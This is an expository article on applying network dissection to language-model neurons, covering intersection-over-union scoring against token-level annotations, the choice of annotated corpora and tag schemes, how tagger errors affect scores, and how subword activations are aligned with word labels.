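# Matching language model neurons to concepts with token-level annotations instead of segmentation masks

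## How network dissection labels a unit in an image model, and what text must supply instead

Network dissection is a method for attaching a name, such as "dog" or "brick", to a single unit of a neural network. A network turns its input into numbers, layer after layer, and a unit is one of the places where such a number appears. Training doesn't label the units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to. The older way was to look at the pictures that activated a unit most strongly and write down what they had in common, which is slow and depends on who is looking. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used pictures in which people had already marked the objects, and measured how closely the marked areas matched the areas where each unit was active.

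Text has no areas to compare, so researchers labelling a language model's units must base the comparison on words that annotators have labelled for part of speech, syntax, entity type or topic. Most of the arithmetic still applies, but several of the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

### The procedure on images

The networks in the 2017 work are convolutional. A unit in such a network is a small filter that the network applies at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of numbers, the unit's activation map, with high values where the picture matches the filter's pattern. The grid is much coarser than the picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 scene classifier in which each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer reduces a picture of 224×224 pixels to a map of 14×14 values.

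The concepts come from Broden (the "broadly and densely labelled dataset"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197, which is less than the sum of these counts, presumably because some words fall under more than one category. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped 29 overly general words and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

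With a network and Broden in hand, the procedure for one unit runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map for each. No training is involved.
2. Pool all the stored values, over all images and positions, and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Each unit gets its own threshold, since one unit's values may run ten times higher than another's.
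3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest map values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The resulting yes-or-no picture is the unit's activation mask.
5. Compare that mask with the concept mask, the yes-or-no picture of where annotators marked the concept, and do so for every concept in Broden.
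6. Keep the concept with the best score. If the score exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The score in step 5 is intersection over union (IoU). Write $M_k(x)$ for the activation mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the mask of concept $c$ on the same image:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Both counts are totaled over the whole dataset before the division, so a few pictures where the masks happen to overlap can't give a unit a good score. The counts exclude pictures that have no label in the concept's category, because a picture that nobody annotated for materials gives no evidence about "wood". A score of 1 would mean that the two masks coincide everywhere, and 0 that they never overlap.

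Real scores are near the bottom of that range. The best bus and airplane detectors that Zhou and colleagues found score above 0.25. The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects how many units count as detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks stays stable.

A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In the 2020 work, one VGG-16 unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on photographs from a different dataset. By then Bau and colleagues had switched to using the top 1% of activations and to concept masks drawn by a segmentation network instead of human annotators. The low scores are partly due to the masks. In one block of results in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025),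 the average IoU is 0.077 with human masks and between 0.189 and 0.276 with masks from segmentation models, while detection accuracy barely changes.

To test whether people agree with the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowdworkers 15 highlighted image patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units that people could describe, which were 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden's colour and texture labels could not adequately describe what the early units respond to, and a unit whose concept is missing from the dataset can only score badly or get the wrong label.

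A unit can pass the IoU threshold with the wrong label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that responds to sports grounds in general, but whose best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Allowing labels joined by "or", "and" and "not" raised the score to 0.17, with a formula that also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts.

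A prior question is whether single units deserve names at all. A layer carries the same information whichever axes are used to describe it. If its 256 numbers are rotated into 256 random mixtures of themselves and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes the same function. Bau and colleagues tried this on AlexNet and found 80% fewer distinct concepts among the mixtures than among the original units. That result comes from an image classifier, and it would need to be tested separately in language models.

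### What a unit is in a language model

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of this work on text, uses the example sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA".

The sentence has eight tokens, where a token is one occurrence of a word in the text. Before a language model processes the sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. Common words such as "the" stay whole, while a rarer word such as "Netanyahu" may be split into three or four pieces. Engineers often call these pieces tokens too, so "subwords" is a clearer name for them.

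The model first looks up a stored vector, a list of numbers, for each subword. This vector is the same wherever the subword occurs. Each layer then updates every vector using the others. After a few layers, the vector for "capital" in "capital of USA" depends on "of USA", so it differs from the vector for "capital" in "capital gains tax". A vector that depends on the surrounding text in this way is called a contextual representation.

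A unit is one coordinate of that vector at a given layer. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of the text work, the vector at each layer has 768 coordinates, so each layer has 768 units. When the model processes the sentence, each unit produces one number, called an activation, for "Obama", another for "receives", and so on. If the tokenizer has split a word, researchers have to decide how to combine its activations into one. A language model unit's activations form a row that already lines up with the words people annotate, while a convolutional unit's activations form a grid that corresponds to patches of the picture.

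*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) averages a convolutional unit's grid of activations into one number per image because it tests descriptions against whole images. Text researchers similarly combine the activations of the words in a phrase or sentence when the concept applies to the whole phrase or sentence.

### The substitutions

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a unit as any function that turns an input into one number, and divides every test of a unit's label into four parts: the metric, the source of the concept labels, the granularity (whole input, pixel or token) and the dataset. Dissection can be adapted to text by keeping the metric and replacing the other three parts. Of the 19 studies the paper compares, one scores language units against labelled data token by token. It uses the F1-score, which always ranks candidate labels in the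 same order as IoU.

The pixel becomes the token. The segmentation mask becomes a row of yes-or-no labels, one per token. Here is the example sentence with three of the five annotation schemes that Sajjad and colleagues show for it, their tags spelled out:

| Token | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Position in phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | person | starts a noun phrase |
| receives | verb, third person singular present | present event | starts a verb phrase |
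| Netanyahu | proper noun | person | starts a noun phrase |
| in | preposition | relation | starts a prepositional phrase |
| the | determiner | definite | starts a noun phrase |
| capital | common noun | relation | continues a noun phrase |
| of | preposition | relation | starts a prepositional phrase |
| USA | proper noun | place | starts a noun phrase |

The concept mask for "person" marks only the first and third tokens, "Obama" and "Netanyahu". Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold on "Obama", "Netanyahu" and "USA". The unit's mask and the "person" mask share two tokens and together cover three, so their IoU is 0.67. The "proper noun" mask covers the same three tokens as the unit's mask, so their IoU is 1 and the unit gets the label "proper noun". On a real corpus, we count tokens across all sentences, just as the image method counts pixels across all images.

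A token in the table can carry several labels at once, as a pixel on the black cat's leg does. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), which still scores image units by IoU, distinguishes locations with exactly one label from locations with several. In text with more than one layer of annotation, every token has several labels.

In text, the sentence takes the place of the image and supplies the context in which the model processes each token. Some text work scores units on whole sentences instead of tokens. Mu and Andreas, for example, applied dissection to a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and they scored its units on 10,000 sentence pairs. Their concepts were statements such as "the second sentence contains the word 'sitting'", for the 2,000 most common words and for parts of speech. Since those units output zero when inactive,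 they counted a unit as active whenever its output was above zero, instead of using the 0.5% threshold. They worked with sentence pairs because the word-by-word units in such a model lie far from its final decision. As a result, a match shows which pairs activate a unit, but not which word in them does.

For text, one or more annotated corpora replace Broden. The rule about skipping unlabelled pictures still applies, so a part-of-speech concept needs text tagged for part of speech, and an entity concept needs text with entities marked. These annotations can come from a program. Mu and Andreas took their part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger in the same year that Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to produce the image masks.

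### What no longer holds

Token labels remove the need to enlarge the activation map, a step that introduces error in image models. Each cell of VGG-16's final map corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels, so even an ideal airplane unit would extend past the edges of the wings and score lower. A token either has the label "verb" or doesn't. Similar boundary errors arise only for concepts that span several words, where a unit may activate on "York" but not on "New". If the 0.04 cut-off makes any allowance for blurred outlines, token labels don't need it.

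Context causes more trouble because the vector for one token in BERT can draw on any other token in the input. A convolutional unit draws on a fixed-size window centred on each position, and the interpolation in step 3 uses those centres as its anchors. A BERT unit that is active on "in" may be responding to the preposition or to the capital city that follows it. The labels describe only the word itself, so they don't show where in the sentence the information came from.

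Words also repeat exactly, which patches of a photograph almost never do. "In" and "of" are the two prepositions in the example, and a few word types (distinct word forms, each counted once) account for most of the prepositions in any English text. A unit that responds only to the form "of" will therefore overlap well with "preposition", even though it does not respond to prepositions in general.

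Concepts also differ widely in frequency. Broden has an average of 38 images per scene label and 59,250 per colour. In text, frequencies vary widely even within a single annotation scheme, since nouns appear every few words while the name of a particular month may be missing for pages. The original settings work poorly for common concepts. A unit that fires on 0.5% of tokens cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 with any concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if it fires only on tokens with that label, so it typically could not be matched to "noun".

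For rare concepts, the choice of metric matters more than the threshold. A unit that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a concept found on one token in a thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by adding false labels to a correct concept until it doubled in size, then checking whether the score fell. When units fired on more than a tenth of inputs, the score fell for every metric except recall. When units fired rarely, accuracy and several other metrics hardly changed, but IoU still fell, which is a fair reason to keep using it for text.

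### Two directions of search

Scoring every unit against every concept produces a large table, with units as rows and concepts as columns. Researchers read it in two ways.

Reading along a row shows which concept fits a unit. Network dissection works in this direction, which Sajjad and colleagues call concept search. For text, researchers have often gone back to inspection. In 2017, Kádár and colleagues collected the 20 five-word stretches that activated each unit most and named the pattern by hand. In 2019, Na and colleagues automated part of this process. They parsed the sentences that activated a unit most, took words and phrases from the parse as candidate concepts, and built artificial sentences around each candidate to see whether the unit responded.

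Reading down a column shows which units match a given concept. Sajjad and colleagues call this neuron search, and most text studies work in this direction. Of the seven corpus-based and classifier-based studies in their comparison, five start from a concept and return a ranked list of units. The score need not be IoU. Suau and colleagues treated the raw activation as a prediction of the concept and computed its average precision, and Antverg and Belinkov compared mean activations. Sajjad and colleagues also class Mu and Andreas's method as neuron search, which is debatable because its formula fixes a unit and searches for the concept that maximises the score.

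The two readings can disagree. The best unit for "month" may match "proper noun" even better, so it ranks first for "month" but is named "proper noun". Dissection can leave a unit unnamed when no concept clears the cut-off, whereas a ranking always puts some unit first, even if it matches the concept poorly. Both readings score each unit alone, so a concept that the model spreads over twenty units may show up only weakly in each. This is the main reason to use probes, which are classifiers that learn to predict a concept from all the units at once.

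## Choosing annotated text for parts of speech, syntax, entities and topics

The columns of that table come from the annotated text the researcher picks, so the choice of corpus limits the results. Linguists annotated most of these corpora for their own purposes, and their schemes differ in how finely they divide words and in whether a label applies to a word, a phrase, a pair of words or a whole document.

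### One sentence in every scheme

The Parallel Meaning Bank is a collection of translated texts that a group at the University of Groningen annotates for meaning. Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues introduce it in *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (2020) with the sentence "Alfred Nobel invented dynamite in 1866". The table below gives the sentence's labels in seven schemes.

| Word | Penn tag | Universal tag | Chunk | CCG supertag | Dependency relation | Semantic tag | Named entity |
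|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | NNP | PROPN | B-NP | `N/N` | subject of "invented" | PER, jointly with "Nobel" | person |
| Nobel | NNP | PROPN | I-NP | `N` | continues the name "Alfred" | PER, jointly with "Alfred" | person |
| invented | VBD | VERB | B-VP | `(S\NP)/NP` | root of the sentence | EPS (past event) | none |
| dynamite | NN | NOUN | B-NP | `N` | object of "invented" | CON (concept) | none |
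| in | IN | ADP | B-PP | `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP` | marks the role of "1866" | REL (relation) | none |
| 1866 | CD | NUM | B-NP | `N` | modifier of "invented" | YOC (year) | date |

The Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and colleagues published in 1993, is a corpus of English, much of it newspaper text. Its part-of-speech tags combine word class with inflection, so VBD is a past-tense verb and NNP is a singular proper noun. Universal Dependencies (UD), which annotates many languages in one scheme, has only 17 tags and labels both "invented" and "invents" as VERB. The 17 tags are noun, proper noun, pronoun, verb, auxiliary, adjective, adverb, adposition (mostly prepositions), determiner, numeral, particle, coordinating conjunction, subordinating conjunction, interjection, punctuation, symbol and a class for everything else.

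The next three columns describe syntax. The chunks are the phrase positions from the Obama example and come from a shared task (a competition on a common dataset) at the CoNLL conference in 2000. B- marks a word that starts a phrase, and I- marks one that continues it. Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) gives each word a supertag that shows what the word must combine with. The supertag of "invented" means that it takes a noun phrase (NP) on its right, then another on its left, to form a sentence (S). A dependency relation links two words directly, as when "dynamite" is the object of "invented".

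Abzianidze and Bos designed the semantic tags in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (2017) because part-of-speech tags group together words with quite different meanings. In the Penn scheme, "and", "or" and "but" are all coordinating conjunctions, "no" and "every" are both determiners, and the "have" of "have gone" gets the same kind of tag as the "have" that means "own". The 73 semantic tags, in 13 groups, distinguish these cases and include separate tags for months, days of the week, decades and clock times. They ignore some grammatical distinctions, so a colour word gets the same tag as a noun and as an adjective. A unit that fires on "green" in both uses will fit the semantic tag better than either Penn tag, which is evidence that it responds more to meaning than to grammar.

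Named-entity labels mark names and similar expressions. MUC-7, a 1998 evaluation of programs that extract information from text, used seven types: person, organization, location, date, time, money and percentage. Abzianidze and Bos include these types in their own tag set and split locations into places with a political or social community, such as Paris, and places without one, such as the Alps.

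WordNet and LIWC are word lists, so they have no column. WordNet sorts word senses into a hierarchy in which dynamite is a kind of explosive. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts words into psychological categories such as affect, work and space. A topic label such as "history of chemistry" would apply to the article containing the sentence.

### How much labelled text exists

Researchers call a label "gold" if a person has made or checked it. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used the gold tags of GUM, an English treebank in the UD scheme with 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens. They chose it because it mixes academic, legal, news, blog, social media and wiki text, and because it contains all 17 tags. For the older schemes, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*,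 list the sizes of the datasets they used. The sizes given here are totals for the training, development and test portions.

| Labels | Different labels | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| UD parts of speech (GUM) | 17 | 14,353 |
| Chunks (CoNLL-2000) | 22 | 12,735 |
| Penn Treebank parts of speech | 44 | 40,322 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 52,829 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 43,413 |

A program presumably supplied most of the labels in the table's semantic tagging dataset. According to *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), the Parallel Meaning Bank then had gold semantic tags for 2,814 English sentences, or 20,098 tokens. The dataset in the table is almost 19 times as large.

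In the Meaning Bank, a chain of programs first labels each document, people correct what they can, and the corrections are used to retrain the programs. Abzianidze and colleagues grade the result as gold (fully corrected by hand), silver (partly corrected) or bronze (uncorrected). Release 3.0.0 has 8,403 gold, 97,598 silver and 146,371 bronze documents in English, so about 3% of the English documents are gold. For other languages, the project copies many labels from the English version by matching words in the translation, which can introduce further errors where the word order differs.

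### From phrases, relations and documents to token masks

Part-of-speech tags, semantic tags and CCG supertags already give a yes or no for every token, but they don't always divide text into the same tokens. For part-of-speech tagging, "20-year-old man from New Zealand" has five tokens. For semantic tagging, Abzianidze and Bos prefer six, because they split the age into three and treat "New Zealand" as one. Using both kinds of tag on the same text requires choosing one way to divide it and copying the label of a joined name to each of its parts.

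Chunks and entities cover spans, and the easy way to convert them is to mark every token in the span. This erases the boundaries between adjacent spans, so the two noun phrases in "gave Mary flowers" become one unbroken stretch. It also penalises a unit that fires on "York" but not on "New". If every place name in a text has two words, a unit that fires on the second word of each name and nowhere else gets an IoU of only 0.5 for "place". Treating the B- and I- tags as separate concepts preserves the boundaries, but "first word of a noun phrase" is a less natural concept to look for.

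Relations lose more when converted to masks, because a dependency relation involves two tokens and a mask can only mark them one at a time. If we mark the dependent, "dynamite" counts as "object", but the mask leaves out which verb it is the object of. Marking the verb instead gives a different concept, "verb with an object", on different tokens. A match with either mask doesn't establish that the unit tracks the link between the two words. The same problem affects two of the Meaning Bank's other layers, thematic roles (who did what to whom) and co-reference (which earlier name a pronoun stands for). CCG supertags partly address this by encoding a word's syntactic surroundings in its own label, but this takes 1,272 labels, many of them rare.

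Word lists label tokens immediately by lookup, but they ignore context. A list of spatial words that includes "in" will also mark the "in" of "in 1866", which refers to time.

Topic labels are the hardest to convert. Suppose a 300-token article is labeled "chemistry" and a unit fires only on its six chemical terms. If we mark all 300 tokens, the IoU is 6/300, or 0.02, even though the unit is a nearly ideal chemistry detector. We could instead score whole documents, much as Mu and Andreas scored sentence pairs, and count the unit as active if it exceeds its threshold anywhere in the text. This has the same drawback as their method, and it also makes the score depend on document length. A unit that fires at random on 0.5% of tokens has a 10% chance of firing somewhere in a 20-token sentence, but a 78% chance in a 300-token article.

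### What a tagger's mistakes do to a unit's score

Automatic taggers can label any text, including text similar to the model's training data. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used automatic taggers in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which introduced linguistic correlation analysis (LCA), a method that ranks units by their weight in a trained classifier. They randomly sampled 20,000 sentences from the training data of their translation models and took 4,000 more from official test sets. They tagged English with MXPOST, French with TreeTagger and German with LoPar, which also supplied the German morphological labels.

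The effect of a tagger's errors on IoU is easy to work out for an ideal unit, one that fires on exactly the tokens that truly carry the concept. Let $R$ be the tagger's recall, the share of true instances that it labels, and $P$ its precision, the share of its labels that are right. The unit's score against the tagger's mask is then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1}$$

A perfect unit scores 0.94 if precision and recall are both 0.97, 0.82 if both are 0.90, and 0.54 if both are 0.70. Real units score so far below 1 that losses of this size rarely matter for common tags.

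Rare labels are more vulnerable to tagger errors, because a tagger's overall accuracy barely reflects its accuracy on them. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a month, and that a tagger finds every month but also wrongly labels one other token in a thousand as "month". The tagger is right about 99.9% of tokens, but half of its "month" labels are wrong, so a unit that activates on exactly the real months scores 0.5.

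Errors can also raise a score if they follow a pattern. If a tagger labels every capitalised word as a proper noun, its proper-noun mask will match a unit that responds to capital letters. Dalvi and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-based classifiers to tag news text for part of speech, semantic tags, chunks and supertags, then compared those labels with BERT's own groupings of words. If BERT tends to confuse two tags, the same confusion can appear in both the labels and the groupings, and count as agreement. A tagger unrelated to the model under study would avoid this, though perhaps it would be less accurate.

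In the LCA study, giving each English word its most frequent part-of-speech tag agrees with MXPOST on 91.6% of test tokens, and a classifier that uses the translation model's activations agrees on 93.5%. A tagger that mislabels 2% of tokens would have an error rate at least as large as this 1.9-point difference, and Dalvi and colleagues give no error rates for their tagger. For semantic tags, where they used an existing annotated dataset, the most-frequent-tag baseline reaches 84.2% and the classifier 90.1%. Semantic tags depend more on context, so they're the better choice for finding out whether a unit does more than recognise particular words.

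Hand-made labels have errors too, and Abzianidze and colleagues call semantic annotation hard even for trained linguists. But a person's mistakes are less likely to coincide with a language model's. That is a good reason to prefer hand-made labels when there are enough of them, and to check a sample of the automatic labels by hand when there aren't.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

A unit might fire on every animal name and nothing else. None of the seven schemes has a label for animals, so the unit's best match is "noun" or a similarly broad label. If one token in five is a noun and one in a thousand names an animal, the IoU with "noun" is 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. The unit fails the usual cut-off and stays unnamed, although it behaves consistently. This is the closed vocabulary problem, in which a low score doesn't show whether a unit has no consistent meaning or the corpus has no label for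 what it detects.

WordNet would help with the animal unit, but not with a unit for decimal numbers that refer to money. Language models do make distinctions of that kind. Dalvi and colleagues (2022) sorted BERT's final-layer word vectors into 1,000 groups, one of which held decimals used for sums of money and another decimals used for percentages. Both have the Penn tag "cardinal number". Of the 1,000 groups, 30% matched a Penn tag, meaning that at least 90% of the group's tokens had that tag. Only 10% matched a semantic tag, 3.9% a WordNet category and 1.5% a LIWC category. These percentages describe groups of word vectors and don't carry over to single units, but they suggest that standard vocabularies miss many of the distinctions language models make. Annotators could name most of the groups they examined, and those names became the labels of the BERT ConceptNet dataset.

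### Atlas: a vocabulary made by machine

A language model can write the labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this at the company Guide Labs, as they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their system, Atlas, annotated 1.5 trillion tokens of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code using 33,732 different labels. About 33,600 of the labels describe content, and most of the rest describe tone.

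Madsen and colleagues started with 6.6 million documents, which they split into 44 million chunks because long documents often change topic. One document about Pokémon, for example, yielded a chunk on the odds of finding a rare creature in the game and another on an episode of the TV series. Each chunk is a run of whole sentences, usually about 150 tokens of web text or 256 of mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote free-form tags for every chunk, about 500 million in total and 14 million distinct. The researchers grouped the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Finally, they trained a smaller model to predict the resulting labels and ran it over the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

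A language model did most of the checking. It rated how well each label fitted its chunk from 1 to 5, and Madsen and colleagues counted 2 or above as a success, meaning the concept is at least minimally present. By that lenient standard, 98% of the labels derived from the original tags passed, with an average score of 3.50. The smaller model's predicted labels, which are the ones on the full corpus, averaged 2.94 on held-out text. People rated samples of 50 chunks in the earlier stages and gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model judge did.

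A separate study tested whether the concepts make sense to people. For 100 concepts, nine annotators tried to name the concept after seeing only the words most strongly associated with it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and between 2.08 and 2.72 for names borrowed from related concepts. This is decent evidence that the names suit the words, at least for the concepts in the sample, but it doesn't test whether the right chunks carry the label.

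Madsen and colleagues built Atlas to train a language model rather than to analyze one. Their model, Steerling-8B, routes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, and the Atlas labels supervise that layer during training. Chunk labels are enough for this because the training combines a concept's activations $k_t$ on the chunk's tokens (in practice, those the model has to reconstruct) into one probability, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, which is high if at least one token activates the concept strongly. The model learns which token that should be during training.

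Dissection would need a token mask, and Atlas has no token labels. A researcher could score units on whole chunks, but this would lose location, as described above. Another option is to mark the words that appear unusually often in each concept's chunks, but that turns Atlas into a word list. Atlas's labels are also incomplete, so a concept may be present in a chunk that isn't labelled with it. IoU treats every unlabelled chunk as lacking the concept, so a unit that correctly fires on an unlabelled mention would score lower.

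### Picking a corpus

Genre is the first thing to consider when choosing a corpus, because it determines which concepts appear. Newspaper text has many company names but few greetings or questions, so there would be almost nothing to match with a unit for greetings. GUM is safer in this respect. Its sentences are also longer, averaging almost 18 tokens, compared with about 7 in the Meaning Bank's gold English sentences of 2017. Seven tokens will rarely provide enough context for a unit that responds only after a clause or two. Even Atlas reflects its sources, with 38% of its concepts in the sciences.

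Annotated text may also overlap with the model's training data. This matters less when describing a model than when testing its ability, but a unit may still behave differently on a passage that the model has memorised. Public treebanks are probably in the training data of any recent model. Holding back part of one, as Bondielli and colleagues did with GUM's test portion, only guards against labels that happen to fit the sentences used to choose them. A small set of newly written sentences is therefore a useful supplement. Bondielli and colleagues built one by putting 160 nouns and 20 verbs into simple templates such as "I see the dog".

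It's worth counting a concept's examples before running anything. A concept that occurs on one token in 10,000 has about 25 examples in all of GUM, so a single wrong label shifts the result by 4%. The number of different words among the examples also matters, because some units respond only to a single form, such as "of". Bondielli and colleagues found that their classifiers did worse on tags that are infrequent or cover a varied set of words.

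Finer labels have fewer examples each. They can also lower the measured match between a model and the labels. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the Penn tags into nine broad classes, the share of BERT's word groups that matched one rose from 30% to 50%, so a finer scheme would have made BERT look less orderly than it is. Researchers can easily merge fine labels, but splitting a coarse one means annotating the text again. A nested scheme, such as the 73 semantic tags in their 13 groups, lets a researcher score units at both levels and keep whichever fits. It is also wise to note the version of the tag set. Between versions 0.6 and 0.7, Abzianidze and Bos dropped 15 semantic tags and added 13, and they split the old tag for quantities into one for exact numbers and one for words like "many".

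## Lining up word labels with model activations

An annotated corpus has one label per word, while each unit in a language model produces one activation per subword. To compare them, researchers have to work out which subwords belong to which word, reduce each word's activations to a single number, and decide how large that number must be for the unit to count as active.

### Matching by character position

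Word labels can't be matched to activations by position alone, because tokenizers split text in different places. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a toolkit for this kind of analysis and gives the example "A good-looking house". The tokenizers of BERT and GPT-2 both split "good-looking" into "good", "-" and "looking", so three words become five subwords. BERT's tokenizer also adds a marker at each end of the input that doesn't correspond to any word. Even a single tokenizer can split the same word differently depending on context. The tokenizer for FlauBERT, a French model, keeps "qu'" whole in one context but splits off the apostrophe when "on" follows.

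Character positions are the same for every tokenizer. Counting from 0, "good-looking" runs from position 2 up to, but not including, position 14. Its three subwords run from 2 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 to 14. Bondielli and colleagues assign a subword that runs from $s$ to $e$ to a word that runs from $t_{\text{start}}$ to $t_{\text{end}}$ whenever

$$s < t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad e > t_{\text{start}}$$

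This means the two share at least one character. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the preceding space to a subword, so its "good" starts at position 1 instead of 2. The rule still assigns it to the right word.

A problem arises when one subword overlaps two words. Universal Dependencies divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", but a tokenizer may divide it into "don" and "'t", so "don" overlaps both words. If the researcher takes the leftmost subword of each word, "do" and "n't" get the same activations despite having different labels. Taking the last subword avoids this problem here, because "n't" gets the activations of "'t".

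### One number for three subwords

Suppose that two units both have a threshold of 2.0 and produce these activations on "good-looking" (the numbers are invented):

| Unit | "good" | "-" | "looking" | Leftmost | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.4, inactive | 1.7, inactive | 3.6, active |
| B | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.5, active | 2.2, active | 1.2, inactive |

The annotators' label for the word is "adjective". Whether unit A gets credit for it depends entirely on which column the researcher uses.

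In their study of BERT's word groups, Dalvi and colleagues averaged the activations of each word's subwords. Averaging uses every subword, but it dilutes a strong response. If a unit responds to only one of three subwords and outputs zero on the other two, that response has to reach 6.0 for the average to reach 2.0. Long and rare words are therefore less likely to count as active than short ones.

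Bondielli and colleagues used the activation at each word's leftmost subword. They argue that this is where the word's identity first becomes available to the model, and that averaging would mix in activations from subwords that only continue the word. Their point about averaging is fair, but the first claim is doubtful for the model they studied, Llama-3-8B, because it processes text from left to right. When it processes "good" in "good-looking", it has not yet received "-looking", so the leftmost subword gives the whole word only when the tokenizer hasn't split it.

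Most published comparisons favour the last subword. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) describes small classifiers trained on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. For predicting the case of Finnish nouns from mBERT, the first subword gave 33.0% accuracy and the last gave 90.7%, presumably because Finnish marks case with endings. The only exception in 14 tests of word form was Arabic noun case, where the first subword was about three points better. For named entities, the two differed little except in the lowest layers. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports 82.6% for the last subword and 75.3% for the average of the subwords in the model mT5.

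These classifiers used whole vectors, so the results are only indirect evidence about any single unit. The choice also matters less in English than in Finnish. Ács and colleagues found that mBERT's tokenizer splits 14.3% of English words and 67.3% of Finnish ones. But the English words it splits tend to be rare words and names, so the choice will affect a concept such as "person" more than "determiner".

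Findings about left-to-right models also support using the last subword. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) finds that a representation of the whole word emerges there, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which tests models from BERT to Llama-3.1, uses the last subword because of such findings. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this happens in Llama-2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied the output of the attention step in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero), which moves information between positions, from the "poor" run into the "error" run at the position of "or". The vector for "error" came to resemble the one for "poor". Over thousands of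 such pairs, this single substitution closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful reconstructions.

Below that layer, the vector at the last subword contains nothing about the earlier ones, so the last subword is a good choice only from that layer upwards. In the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the assembly took one to ten layers, depending mostly on how the model encodes word position. The assembly can also fail. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

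### Left context and full context

The same restriction applies between words. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the vector at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, whereas in BERT it also depends on the words after it. After "in the", the word "capital" therefore has the same vector in GPT-2 or Llama whether the text continues "of USA" or "gains tax", so no unit at that position can distinguish the two senses.

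When a label depends on later words, the score a unit in a left-to-right model can get is limited. In "They have gone" and "They have money", annotators label the first "have" an auxiliary and the second a main verb, but at "have" the model has processed only "They have" in both cases. A unit therefore fires on both occurrences or on neither. If the two uses are equally common after "They", the best possible IoU with "auxiliary" on these tokens is 0.5. A low score then reflects the researcher's choice to read the unit at "have", and the model may well distinguish the two uses one word later.

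Part-of-speech tags usually don't depend on later words. For example, "dynamite" is a noun whatever follows. Labels that describe a word's role in the sentence are more likely to depend on later words. The CCG supertag of "invented" specifies that a noun phrase comes next, and "Alfred" can be identified as part of a subject only once the verb appears.

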